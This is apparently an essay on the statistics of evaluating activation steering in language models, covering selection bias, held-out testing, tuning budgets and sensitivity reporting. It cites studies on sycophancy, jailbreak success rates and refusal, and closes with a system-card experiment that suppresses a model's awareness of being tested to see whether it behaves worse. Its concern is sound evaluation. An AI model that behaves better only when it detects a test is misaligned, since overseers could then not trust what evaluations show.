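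| Versions | Answers per prompt from each version | Total answers | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 300 | 5.8 |
| 1 | 20 | 6,000 | 5.3 |
| 5 | 1 | 1,500 | 3.0 |

Sampling twenty times as many answers barely reduces the error, because nearly all the remaining error comes from having only one version of the intervention. Building five versions reduces it much more, with a quarter as many answers.

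Published error bars often cover only one of these sources. Liu and colleagues' 95% intervals, between ±0.2 and ±0.5 points, reflect only the variation across five sampling seeds. With 1,221 questions and an accuracy near 50%, the choice of questions alone gives each accuracy a margin of about ±2.8 points. The gain from steering is less uncertain because both conditions use the same questions, but variation across seeds doesn't measure how much less. Mráz and Shenk's error bars likewise cover five repeats with one vector per layer.

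Which sources of variation matter depends on the claim. Someone who plans to deploy one particular vector needs enough prompts and samples to find its failures, but doesn't need to know how other versions would have performed. A claim that the method works requires testing several versions, because a single fine-tuning run may have produced an unusually strong or weak vector, and sampling more answers with that vector wouldn't reveal whether it was unusual.

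## Choosing the strength without using the test data

Every score in a sweep depends partly on luck, because it comes from a limited number of prompts and answers. If a researcher picks the strength with the highest score, she will tend to pick one whose score was raised by luck, and that score will probably fall when she tests the strength again.

### Why the best result in a sweep is too good

Suppose the sycophancy researcher tries ten strengths that all work equally well. With each of them, the model corrects a wrong user on 50% of prompts. She measures each strength on 250 separate prompts, so the standard error of each score is

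√(0.5 × 0.5 / 250) = 3.2 percentage points

The highest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, or 4.9 points here. So she should expect her best strength to score about 55%, even though it's no better than the others. She measures the unsteered model only once, so its score isn't inflated in this way, and her estimate of the gain from steering is also about 5 points too high.

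In practice, she would probably run every strength on the same prompts. An easy set of prompts then raises all ten scores together, without making any one strength look better than the rest. If the errors in each pair of scores have a correlation of ρ, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − ρ).

| Settings tried | 250 separate prompts each | 1,000 separate prompts each | Same 250 prompts, ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
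| 2 | 1.8 points | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 4.9 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 7.9 | 4.0 | 3.5 |

Reusing the same prompts for every strength usually reduces the bias, but if the prompts that suit one strength are the ones on which another fails, the errors are negatively correlated and the bias grows. The bias is smaller when one strength is clearly the best, because chance then rarely determines which strength scores highest.

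### Tuning on one half and testing on the other

The simplest remedy is to use a separate test set, because a strength that scored well by chance on the calibration prompts won't have the same luck on new ones. Kelkar and colleagues did this when they compared a vector built to control sycophancy with ready-made vectors for roles such as Skeptic, Judge and Devil's Advocate.

In each run, they put 150 questions in a tuning half and 150 in a test half. They kept both orderings of a question's options in the same half, because otherwise the test would have contained near-copies of the tuning questions. They tried eight non-zero strengths, four in each direction. At each strength, they compared the model's preference for the agreeing answer under each vector with the average under ten random vectors. For each vector, they picked the strength with the largest difference in the expected direction.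 They repeated this with five seeds and used the strength picked most often for all three test runs.

Combining the five seeds left only 85–88% of the test questions held out. The tuning and test halves of a single run never overlap, but the final strength depends on all five tuning halves, which include some of the test questions. Using the same split for every seed would have avoided this. The overlap probably matters little, because so few questions could carry chance results from tuning into the test scores, but Kelkar and colleagues didn't measure its effect.

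Holding out test data, however much, also can't correct a bad rule for choosing the strength. The paper's rule ignored whether the text stayed readable. For the Pacifist role on Qwen 3 32B, it picked a strength of 500, at which the model repeated "the truth that is the truth" over and over.

A split also doesn't stop researchers from choosing which results to emphasise. Kelkar and colleagues tested five critical roles but excluded two, Scientist and Contrarian, from their main averages, partly because these needed strengths of opposite sign on the two models. The remaining three averaged 68% of the purpose-built vector's effect on Gemma 2 27B and 98% on Qwen. With all five included, the averages would be 59% and 92%. The paper's appendix gives the results for the excluded roles, so readers can check this.

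### Random vectors as a control

Even if a vector reduces sycophancy on held-out questions, other vectors of the same length might too, so Kelkar and colleagues ran ten random vectors at the same strengths. The table shows the change in the logit difference between the agreeing answer and the other one, so negative numbers mean less sycophancy.

| Model | Vector | Change | Random vectors at the same strength (mean ± standard deviation) |
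|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | Built for sycophancy | −0.88 | −0.22 ± 0.16 |
| | Three critical roles | −0.52 to −0.71 | −0.15 ± 0.15 |
| Qwen 3 32B | Built for sycophancy | −1.97 | −1.10 ± 0.83 |
| | Three critical roles | −1.70 to −2.27 | −0.76 ± 0.91 |

On Gemma, the chosen vectors clearly did more than random ones. On Qwen, random vectors also reduced sycophancy, and their effects varied widely. If those effects follow a bell curve, about 15% of random vectors would do at least as well as the one built for sycophancy. Yet all the chosen vectors in the table passed a significance test in all three test runs. That test compared steered answers with unsteered ones, so it couldn't show whether the chosen vectors did better than random ones.

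The control has to use the same strength as the vector it's compared with. A separate check tested whether steered Qwen still got 16 facts right. The role vectors were applied at strength 200, but the random control vector was applied at 2,000 and produced only repetitive text. The check therefore doesn't show whether Qwen would still have got the facts right with a random vector at strength 200.

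A stricter control would also tune each random vector over the same eight strengths. Each chosen vector could use the best of the eight, while the random ones had to use a strength picked for another vector. Tuning each random vector on the tuning half and testing it on the other half would show how much a search can achieve with a vector that contains no information about sycophancy.

### Cross-validation over 16 openings

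With few prompts, setting half of them aside is expensive. Cross-validation uses every prompt both for choosing and for testing, though never for both at once. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, used it to steer four models towards 50 concepts, such as expressions of trust. The models continued 16 neutral openings (phrases like "The main takeaway is") at 14 strengths from 0.4 to 100, and each continuation got a score that combined concept expression with fluency. Five-fold cross-validation then works like this:

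1. Divide the 16 openings into five groups of three or four.
2. Set one group aside and find the strength with the best average score on the other 12 or 13 openings.
3. Record how that strength scores on the group set aside.
4. Do the same for the other four groups and average the results.

This doesn't require generating more text, because the sweep already includes every strength on every opening. But the five groups may lead to different strengths, so the final average measures how well the selection procedure works rather than any one strength. To choose a single strength, the researcher would apply the rule again to all 16 openings.

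Shafran and Geva followed the same procedure for every method they compared. Their method restricts a linear probe to directions that strongly affect the model's output. It improved the median steering score over ordinary probes by between 17% (on Llama 3.1 8B) and 118% (on Gemma 2 9B). But they used cross-validation only to choose the strength. They also tried five sizes for the restricted set of directions, and their main results use the largest. If they picked that size because of its scores, a little selection bias remains.

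All 16 openings are also of one kind, and Shafran and Geva's results suggest that a setting tuned on them may not suit other text. They computed the direction that best promoted a concept in one context and applied it in another. In the new context, its alignment with the concept's words was at most 40% of that of the context's own best direction, and less than 10% in early layers.

### Fixing the main settings in advance

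Using a fixed strength instead of searching for one also avoids picking a lucky value. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) compared three steering methods with DPO, a form of fine-tuning on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They measured how often jailbreaks got harmful answers out of three models. They always used a strength of 1 for the difference of means and the linear probe, and 0.7 for a flow-based method similar to FLAS.

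They did search for the layer, testing four candidates on 64 harmful requests from StrongREJECT. The main test used the same benchmark and one of the same attacks, apparently with all 313 requests, so they had also used about a fifth of the test requests to choose the layer. With only four candidates, the resulting bias is probably small.

A strength fixed in advance may be a poor guess, so Guan and colleagues later ran a wider sweep of layers and strengths, with 500 attacks and 200 harmless requests for each combination. They reported the sweep as a sensitivity check and did not change their main settings.

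On Llama 3.1 8B, the difference of means made attacks more successful at all 16 combinations of layer and strength, raising their success rate from 38.8% without steering to as much as 61.8%. Its poor result in the main comparison therefore wasn't caused by an unlucky choice within that range. The fixed strength may have put the flow-based method at a disadvantage, though. At layer 12 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, it reduced attack success from 48% to 39% at strength 0.7 and to 26% at strength 1.5, while refusals of harmless requests were almost the same at both strengths.

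In the sweep, layer 8 also seemed better than layer 16, the original choice, for the flow-based method on Llama. After full training, a role-play attack succeeded 7.7% of the time with the intervention at layer 8 and 15.3% of the time at layer 16. Guan and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 20,000 harmless instructions and reapplied both interventions without rebuilding them. After this, the attack succeeded 71.2% of the time with layer 8 and 9.9% with layer 16. If they had switched to layer 8 because of the sweep, their intervention would have failed after an ordinary model update.

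### The best setting for each model and task

Many comparisons instead report each method at its best-performing strength. In *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) introduced COBRAS, which adapts both the direction and the size of the push to each activation. They compared it with seven earlier methods on truthfulness, helpfulness and toxicity. For earlier methods with a comparable strength setting, they tried a strength of 1 and a range that depended on the model (for example, 3–4 for Mistral 7B and 20–23 for Falcon 7B), then reported the best result.

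Their description of this search mentions no separate calibration data. If they picked the winners by the scores in the comparison itself, those scores are somewhat too high, which would make the comparison harder for COBRAS unless it had the same advantage. It may have, because Dalili and colleagues also set its strength separately for each model and swept that strength on two of the comparison's three benchmarks.

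The best strength differed between the two benchmarks on Mistral and Qwen2.5 7B. TruthfulQA has 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. UltraFeedback consists of general instructions, and a separate model judges how helpful the answers are. On Mistral, the share of truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA peaked at a strength of about 0.7, but helpfulness on UltraFeedback fell as strength increased. The same happened on Qwen2.5 7B, where the TruthfulQA peak was at about 0.4. On Llama 3.1 8B, moderate strengths improved results on both benchmarks.

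Tuning the strength for each task is legitimate when the goal is to measure how well a method can work for someone who knows the task and has similar prompts to tune on. Dalili and colleagues built a separate intervention for each task, so giving each its own strength makes sense. Using one strength for all tasks could make a good method look bad just because its best strength varies by task. But a user who must pick one strength can't expect to get all the results tuned this way, because they may come from different strengths.

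Dalili and colleagues also tested interventions built and tuned for TruthfulQA, unchanged, on school mathematics (GSM8K) and exam questions (MMLU). This test is closer to this user's situation. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, in percent.

| Method | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 43.0 | 48.7 | 61.6 |
| Difference of means | 61.0 | 15.8 | 59.8 |
| ODESteer | 62.5 | 20.4 | 60.4 |
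| SphericalSteer | 63.5 | 1.0 | 45.5 |
| COBRAS without a gate | 68.1 | 1.3 | 48.5 |
| COBRAS with a gate | 64.8 | 48.6 | 61.6 |

The gate weakens or switches off steering on prompts that don't resemble the examples used to build the intervention. It prevents nearly all of the damage here, but it has its own settings to tune. With a simpler kind of gate, raising the cut-off from 0.98 to 0.995 improved the TruthfulQA score from 65.5% to 69.2% but reduced GSM8K accuracy from 47.5% to 11.6%. Someone tuning on TruthfulQA alone would have chosen 0.995.

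### Leaving out a whole prompt family

A random split of TruthfulQA wouldn't have prevented that choice. Both halves would have contained the same kind of question, so the test half would have correctly shown that 0.995 works better on TruthfulQA. A random split guards against choosing a setting that scored well by chance, but it only shows how the setting will do on more prompts from the same mix.

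A stronger test leaves out a whole prompt family when choosing the strength. Suppose the researcher has four families of equal size, and the unsteered model corrects wrong users 20% of the time in each. This table uses invented numbers to show the correction rate, in percent, at three strengths.

| Prompt family | α = 2 | α = 4 | α = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, two options | 40 | 60 | 70 |
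| History, two options | 42 | 62 | 68 |
| Medicine, two options | 38 | 58 | 66 |
| Politics, open-ended | 35 | 25 | 10 |

To be careful, she chooses the strength with the highest worst-family score, a rule that resembles the low quantile *FaithSteer-BENCH* allows. With a random split, all four families influence the choice, and she picks strength 2. From the test half, she correctly concludes that every family will score at least 35%.

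Now she leaves politics out. The worst scores among the other three families are 38%, 58% and 66%, so the same rule picks strength 6. The politics score at that strength is 10%, half the rate without steering. If she leaves out any other family instead, the rule still picks strength 2, which gives a score of around 40%. Her rule protects the families she used to choose the strength, but not a new one that behaves differently.

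As with cross-validation, she can reuse the same sweep, because leaving out a family only changes which scores she uses to choose the strength. She can't reuse it if the vector was built partly from examples in that family, because she would have to rebuild the vector without them. She also has to define the families sensibly, since treating the same questions with relabelled options as a new family would teach her little about new kinds of prompts.

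Leaving a family out of the training data is a related but different test. Guan and colleagues trained interventions on one type of harm (cybercrime, physical harm or toxicity) and tested them on the others. The difference of means and the linear probe transferred little, and training them on one type sometimes made the model less safe overall. Because the strengths and layers were already fixed, the experiment tests whether the intervention transfers, not whether a rule for choosing its settings does.

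Leave-one-family-out testing has limits too. Four families give only four results, however many prompts each contains, so they are weak evidence of how often the rule would fail on a new family. A family also stops being unseen once somebody uses its results to make changes. If the researcher sees the 10% on politics and adjusts her rule until it does well there, she needs another family to test the new rule. The same would apply to GSM8K if she used it to choose the cut-off for a gate.

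### Fair tuning budgets

Selection bias also distorts comparisons between methods, because a method with more settings has more chances to score well by luck. Suppose two methods both have a true success rate of 50% at every setting, but one has 50 settings and the other has two. If each setting is tested on its own 250 prompts, the first method's best score will be 5.3 percentage points higher on average.

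Held-out prompts remove that advantage, but not the whole effect of unequal searches. When settings differ in quality, a longer search is more likely to find a good one, and the improvement is real. The comparison then partly measures how much the researchers tuned each method. Every choice counts towards this tuning, so trying five strengths at each of four layers counts as 20 settings. A baseline prompt therefore deserves several attempts at its wording.

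Testing each method at the same number of settings doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either, because the values may suit one method better than another. In their wider sweep, Guan and colleagues tested the difference of means and the linear probe at the same strengths, from 0.5 to 4, with vectors of length 1. On Qwen2.5-14B, none of the 32 combinations reduced attack success by more than about one point. The methods may not work on that model, or the strengths may have been too low to have much effect. Testing higher strengths would help distinguish between these explanations.

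Dalili and colleagues took their strength ranges for the earlier methods, including ODESteer, from the paper that introduced ODESteer. Those ranges may not suit the other methods. On Falcon 7B, the difference of means gave the least toxic text of any method, but the text's perplexity, a measure of how hard it is for another language model to predict, rose from 15 to 76. A lower strength between 1 and 20 might have given a better balance, but they didn't try any for this model.

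A fair comparison gives each method the same calibration prompts, the same selection rule and a similar number of runs, over a range of strengths that suits that method. If the best strength is at the edge of the range, the researcher should extend the range before concluding that the method is weak. She can also plot each method's held-out score against the number of settings tried. If one method scores highest only after 50 settings, another may be better for someone who can try only five.

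## What the studies share, and how to report sensitivity

Eight of the studies described so far chose a setting under one set of conditions and then tested it under others.

| Study | What they tuned | Basis for the choice | What they held fixed | New test | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raj | Layer, strength | Two-option questions | Vector, layer, strength | Other subjects, open-ended answers | Median effect more than halved in other subjects; steering lowered refusal in both directions |
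| *Does Steering Break Your Model?* | Strength | AxBench score in English | Vector, strength | Four other languages | 11 of 13 methods lost more relevance than in English |
| *FaithSteer-BENCH* | Strength | Control score | Vector, layer, strength | Changed prompts, general exams | An added instruction cut refusal scores by up to 0.18; ITI lost 5–11 points on exams |
| Goyal and Daumé | Layer, token position, strength | Harmless and ordinary harmful requests | All three | Adversarial prompts | Safety fell in all 20 combinations |
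| Kelkar and colleagues | Strength | Answer logits on half the questions | Layer, strength | The other half, written answers | One vector made Qwen repeat a phrase over and over |
| Chu and colleagues | Shares of heads and neurons, factors | Two automatic attacks | Shares, factors | New attacks on the edited models | Mistral's safety fell from 87% to 62% |
| Dalili and colleagues | Strength | TruthfulQA | Vector, strength | School mathematics | Without a gate, accuracy fell from 49% to 1% |
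| Mráz and Shenk | Layer | Greedy answers | Vector, layer | Sampled answers | Effect of negative steering fell from 43 to 34 points |

In every row of the table, the failure involved something that wasn't used to choose the setting. Settings did much better on new prompts of the same kind as those used to choose them, as with the frozen interventions that Raj tested. The table can't show how common such failures are, because several of these studies were designed to look for them.

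Most of the studies also tested only one strength under the new conditions, so it's hard to tell whether a vector doesn't suit the new prompts or only needs a different strength.

### Fixed setting, strength curve or separate tuning

Testing at a fixed operating point shows how well a chosen setting will work on prompts it wasn't tuned for. It is most useful before a deployment in which the operator can't choose a new strength for every prompt. *FaithSteer-BENCH* uses this method and acknowledges that a single point doesn't show the full trade-off across strengths.

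A full strength curve shows whether any strength works and how wide the range of working strengths is. It's also the better choice for comparing interventions, because a single strength can hide real differences. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares several directions that make a model refuse. They behave almost identically at the one high strength used for the paper's main results, because refusal is already close to its maximum there. At moderate strengths, the directions related to safety and content policy raise refusals steeply, while those related to requests that are too vague or beyond the model's abilities raise them more gradually.

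As with keep ratios, curves also let readers compare methods at the same level of effect. Suppose method A refuses 95% of harmful requests and 20% of harmless ones at its chosen strength, while method B refuses 85% and 8%. Neither is clearly better, but if A refuses 85% and 5% at a lower strength, it is better than B at that refusal rate. *C-ΔΘ* (2026), which edits a model's weights to make it refuse selected kinds of request, tunes every method on held-out harmful prompts until their refusal rates are comparable, then compares how often they refuse harmless prompts.

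Tuning separately for each task shows what an intervention can achieve when the operator knows the task in advance. This approach suits *Strengthening Target-Language Features* (2026), because software can usually identify a prompt's language before choosing a strength. The study steers Gemma 3 12B towards the language of the question and picks a strength for each language using only validation data. The candidates include strength 0, which leaves the model unsteered. With one strength for all nine languages, the average gain peaked at about 8.6 percentage points, at strength 1.4. The best strength differed between languages, but most languages stayed above the unsteered model over a broad range of strengths, so a single strength would give much of the benefit. Knowing the language isn't always enough, though, since the results for German differed between two tasks.

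Separate tuning also takes more computation. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* that it can take hundreds of sampled answers for each vector. They train the strength together with the direction instead. For a model with n numbers per token, they start the strength at β√n and the direction's entries at a typical size proportional to 1/√n, so that the initial push on each number doesn't depend on n. With n = 4,096 and β = 1, the starting strength is 64.

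This removes the search for each new vector, but somebody still has to tune β, two learning rates, and the direction's initial size once for each layer of a model. A sensitivity report for this method would need to vary those settings. A learned strength can also fail on prompts unlike the training data.

### A sweep in two stages

Suppose the researcher with the sycophancy problem now wants to publish her intervention. She has five prompt families: questions about mathematics, history, medicine and politics in English, and a mixed set in Spanish. She wants to test six strengths, three keep ratios (1%, 5% and 100%) and three temperatures (0.3, 0.7 and 1.0). The full grid has

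6 × 3 × 3 × 5 = 270 cells

The grid requires 135,000 outputs, with 100 prompts per family and five answers per prompt. The unsteered model adds only 15 cells, one for each combination of temperature and family, because the keep ratio has no effect at strength 0.

A staged design is cheaper:

1. Run all six strengths on all five families at one reference setting, here a keep ratio of 5% and T = 0.7. This takes 30 cells.
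2. Pick three strengths and run them at every keep ratio and temperature on every family. This takes 135 cells, but 15 of them are already done.

The total is 150 cells, or 75,000 outputs. The next table gives invented results for the first stage, showing the percentage of mistaken users the model corrects.

| Prompt family | Unsteered | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 3 | α = 4 | α = 6 | α = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
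| Mathematics | 22 | 30 | 41 | 53 | 62 | 74 | 58 |
| History | 20 | 27 | 38 | 50 | 58 | 66 | 49 |
| Medicine | 24 | 31 | 40 | 49 | 55 | 57 | 41 |
| Spanish | 18 | 25 | 31 | 39 | 44 | 40 | 22 |
| Politics | 20 | 26 | 29 | 26 | 21 | 12 | 6 |
| Average | 21 | 28 | 36 | 43 | 48 | 50 | 35 |

The average is highest at strength 6, but at that strength the model corrects fewer users about politics than it does without steering. The researcher decided before the sweep to choose the strength with the largest gain in its worst family, so she picks strength 2, where the smallest gain is 9 points. For the second stage, she uses strengths 1, 2 and 4 to include a value on either side of her choice.

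The second stage can reveal interactions between keep ratio, temperature and family only at these three strengths, so it can't show what the other strengths would do away from the reference setting. Strength 6, for example, was too strong for politics at a keep ratio of 5%. At 1%, the edit is weaker, and strength 6 might give a better result than any setting she tested. A dropped strength might also work at T = 0.3 but produce nonsense at T = 1.0.

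This is a real risk because the share of heads and the amplification factor interacted strongly in the study by Chu and colleagues. Running strength 6 at a keep ratio of 1% on all five families reduces the risk and adds only five cells.

### Testing the chosen setting

She now fixes the strength at 2, the keep ratio at 5% and T at 0.7, and tests this setting on 100 new prompts per family. She samples 20 answers per prompt with steering and 20 without. These results are also invented.

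| Prompt family | Unsteered | Steered | Change, with 95% interval | Prompts made clearly worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 21% | 40% | +19 (14 to 24) | 1% |
| History | 21% | 37% | +16 (11 to 21) | 2% |
| Medicine | 23% | 38% | +15 (10 to 20) | 3% |
| Spanish | 19% | 29% | +10 (5 to 15) | 2% |
| Politics | 20% | 24% | +4 (−2 to +10) | 12% |

The last column shows the percentage of prompts on which the correction rate fell by at least 30 points. To see how often a drop that large happens by chance, she compares the unsteered answers with a second set of 20 unsteered answers per prompt. If 1% of prompts show such a drop in that comparison, the 12% for politics is a real problem, but the 1–3% in the other families may be mostly noise.

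The average gain for politics was 4 points, but there was clear damage on about one question in eight. The gain was also smaller than the 9 points in the sweep, partly because she had chosen the strength whose result in its worst family was best.

All of this takes 112,500 outputs, including the unsteered runs, which is still fewer than the full grid.

### What to publish

The table shows what her report would contain.

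| Item | What she writes |
|---|---|
| Ranges tried, and why | Strengths 1 to 8, because the effect was barely visible below 1 and the text broke down above 8 |
| Selection rule | Largest gain in the worst family, decided before the sweep |
| Every cell | All 150, with correction rate, fluency and agreement with users who are right |
| Unsteered baseline | Same prompts, temperature, top-p and number of answers |
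| Results by family | The table of test results above |
| Worst family | Politics: +4 points, interval −2 to +10 |
| Prompts made worse | 1–3% in four families, 12% in politics |
| Range over which the conclusion holds | In the sweep, corrections rose in every family at strengths 1 to 3, at a keep ratio of 5% and T = 0.7 |

For the last row, she needs more than a positive change to count a strength, because the margin of error for each change is about 5 points and politics gained only 1 point at strength 4. She also states the keep ratio and temperature, because she tested strength 3 only at those values.

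Published studies offer good examples of several of these items. Kelkar and colleagues list every strength they tried and explain that they set the ranges by hand after seeing where each model began to break down. They also report the four vectors they left out of the main analysis. But their strength curves omit the settings at which the model broke down, which readers most need to know about.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), a study of how sycophancy arises in training, includes more of this information. For open-ended answers at one layer, it lists three measures at every strength: sycophancy, coherence, and the ratio of the text's perplexity to that of unsteered answers. A ratio well above 1 is a sign of strange text. For two-option questions, the study also checks that the model still puts enough probability on the permitted answers. Without such a check, a model could seem to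 prefer A to B when it has almost stopped giving either answer. Kelkar and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't check this.

The extra detail changed the conclusion of *Don't Blame The Preferences*. Positive steering, meant to increase sycophancy, had seemed to reduce it on two-option questions. When the vector was applied only to the assistant's part of the conversation, it no longer pushed models towards one answer letter. Two of the three models still showed a small effect in the expected direction, and the third showed none. However, the open-ended results come from only 20 prompts, so individual cells can be imprecise even when all are reported.

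Each steered run needs a matching unsteered baseline. SteerScope rebuilds an intervention from five different sets of examples and gives each version its own unsteered run. It also reports the average gain next to the variation between versions, because an intervention that has no effect would look perfectly stable if judged by variation alone.

Averages across families should be reported with each family's result. In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, ITI on Llama-2-13B-Chat kept an average of 98% of its refusal score under changed prompts, but only 65% in the worst case, which was encoded questions. The model probably couldn't read those questions, so both numbers are hard to interpret without the separate scores.

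Reporting more than one measure of the intended effect also helps. In the study by Kelkar and colleagues, the Skeptic and Judge vectors had similar effects on Qwen's average logit difference (−1.82 and −1.70), but Skeptic reduced the share of sycophantic answers by 18.1 percentage points and Judge by only 4.4. The average logit difference can fall a lot without changing many answers if most of the change is on questions where the logit difference doesn't cross zero.

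Keeping the full outputs lets others correct the scoring. Kelkar and colleagues first used keywords to check steered Qwen's answers on 16 facts, and this check marked only 9 correct when Qwen was steered with the purpose-built sycophancy vector. An AI reviewer later found the right fact in all 16 answers. The keyword scorer had, for instance, counted correct answers as refusals because they contained the words "As an AI". But 99 of the 144 saved answers in this check had reached a 500-character limit, so nobody can assess what came after that.

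One good reason to withhold details is that they could weaken deployed models' safeguards. Goyal and Daumé say they will share their code but not the specific intervention parameters that could do this. Researchers in this position can still publish the scores in every cell.

### Intervals for repeated answers

A cell with 100 prompts and five answers per prompt has 500 answers, but they aren't 500 independent pieces of evidence. If the model nearly always corrects the user on one prompt and never does on another, four more answers to each add little. The usual correction multiplies the variance by

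1 + (K − 1)ρ

where K is the number of answers per prompt and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same prompt. A ρ of 0 means that every prompt has the same correction rate, and a ρ of 1 means that each prompt always gets the same result.

If the correction rate is 50% and ρ is 0.6, the variance is 1 + 4 × 0.6 = 3.4 times as large as for independent answers, so the 500 answers give the same precision as about 147 independent ones. The 95% interval is then ±8.1 points, whereas a formula that ignores the repetition would give ±4.4.

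The researcher can avoid estimating ρ by calculating the change for each prompt, which is its correction rate with steering minus its rate without, and treating the 100 changes as her data. If they have a standard deviation of 27 points, the standard error of their average is 27 / √100 = 2.7 points, and the interval is about ±5 points. She could also use the bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on many random resamples of the data. She would have to resample whole prompts, each with all its answers, rather than individual answers.

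Prompts can also depend on each other. In Goyal and Daumé's adversarial test, for example, an interval for how well steering would work against new attacks has to be computed by resampling the 25 attacks, not the individual cases.

If steering had no effect anywhere, a test at the 5% level would still flag about 7 or 8 of 150 cells by chance. *SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark of side effects on safety, therefore controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged results that are false. It reports every result as a difference from the unsteered model, uses paired tests, and corrects all the results for each steering target together.

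### What no failures can show

The earlier calculation for rare failures also gives an upper limit on the failure rate after a clean test. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in 100 independent trials is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. This equals 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 3%

so a researcher who sees no failures in 100 trials can rule out rates above about 3% with 95% confidence. A convenient approximation for n trials is 3/n.

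Sampling five answers to each of 100 prompts lowers the bound from 3% to 3/500, or 0.6%, only if answers to the same prompt are independent. If each prompt either always fails or never does, the extra answers add no information and the bound stays at 3%. The true bound lies somewhere between the two, so 3% is the safe figure to report.

The bound is much weaker for small tests. In the check by Kelkar and colleagues, Qwen got all 16 facts right with the Skeptic and Judge vectors. Even if those facts were a random sample of what users ask about, the result would be compatible with an error rate of up to 17%. The bound also doesn't apply to families outside the test, however many trials the test includes.

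### Retesting the worst cell

The lowest score in a large sweep is probably too low, for the same reason that the highest is too high. Suppose steering has a true gain of 10 points in all 150 cells, and each measurement has a standard error of 2.7 points. If the errors are independent, the lowest measured gain will average only about 3 points.

The researcher should therefore rerun the few worst cells with new prompts and new answers, and report both results. If a failure remains, she has found conditions under which the intervention really fails, and the rerun gives an estimate of the failure's size that doesn't depend on having picked the lowest number. She shouldn't simply discard the cell as an outlier, because a real failure would also score low.

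### Specification curves

Results in other fields can also depend on how researchers choose to analyze their data. *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen, Tuerlinckx, Gelman and Vanpaemel, 2016) proposed running an analysis on every data set that reasonable processing choices could produce. Its example was a study of the menstrual cycle and women's religious and political attitudes, whose results depended heavily on choices such as how to classify relationships.

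Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020) describe a related method in *Specification Curve Analysis*. A researcher lists all the reasonable, non-redundant ways to run an analysis, plots their results in order of size as a curve, and tests them jointly. A chart below the curve shows which choices produced each result. They applied the method to two published studies. The results on job discrimination against people with distinctively Black names were robust, but the results were not robust in the study of whether hurricanes with female names are deadlier.

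For steering, the researcher could plot the change in each of the 150 cells, ordered from lowest to highest, with the strength, keep ratio, temperature and family marked below each one. Readers could then see if most of the negative results came from politics at high strengths. To test the results jointly, she could repeat the sweep with random vectors of the same length and check how often they produce a curve as favourable as hers.

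The main objection is that researchers still choose the grid. In the first-stage results above, steering raises the correction rate in 28 of 30 cells, or 93%. Without strengths 6 and 8, it would do so in 20 of 20. Adding more high strengths would lower the percentage, and adding more families like mathematics would raise it. None of these changes would affect how well the intervention works at strength 2.

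The share of positive cells is therefore a poor summary of a steering sweep. In the original setting, the specifications are different ways to answer one question, but steering strengths of 2 and 8 are different interventions, so damage at 8 doesn't count against a result at 2. The plot is still useful for finding which settings matter if the researcher explains her ranges and makes them wide enough to include both no visible effect and clear damage.

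### System cards

The same standards apply to system cards, the reports AI companies publish about new models. Some include steering experiments. For example, Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) described suppressing the model's internal representations of being tested to see whether it would behave worse.

A result like this depends heavily on the intervention's strength. If the intervention is too weak, the model may still recognise the test, and its good behaviour proves little. If it's too strong, bad behaviour may come from general damage to the model. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment when the weights are private, so the card needs to give the strengths tried, the coherence of the answers at each one, and the results for random vectors of the same size.
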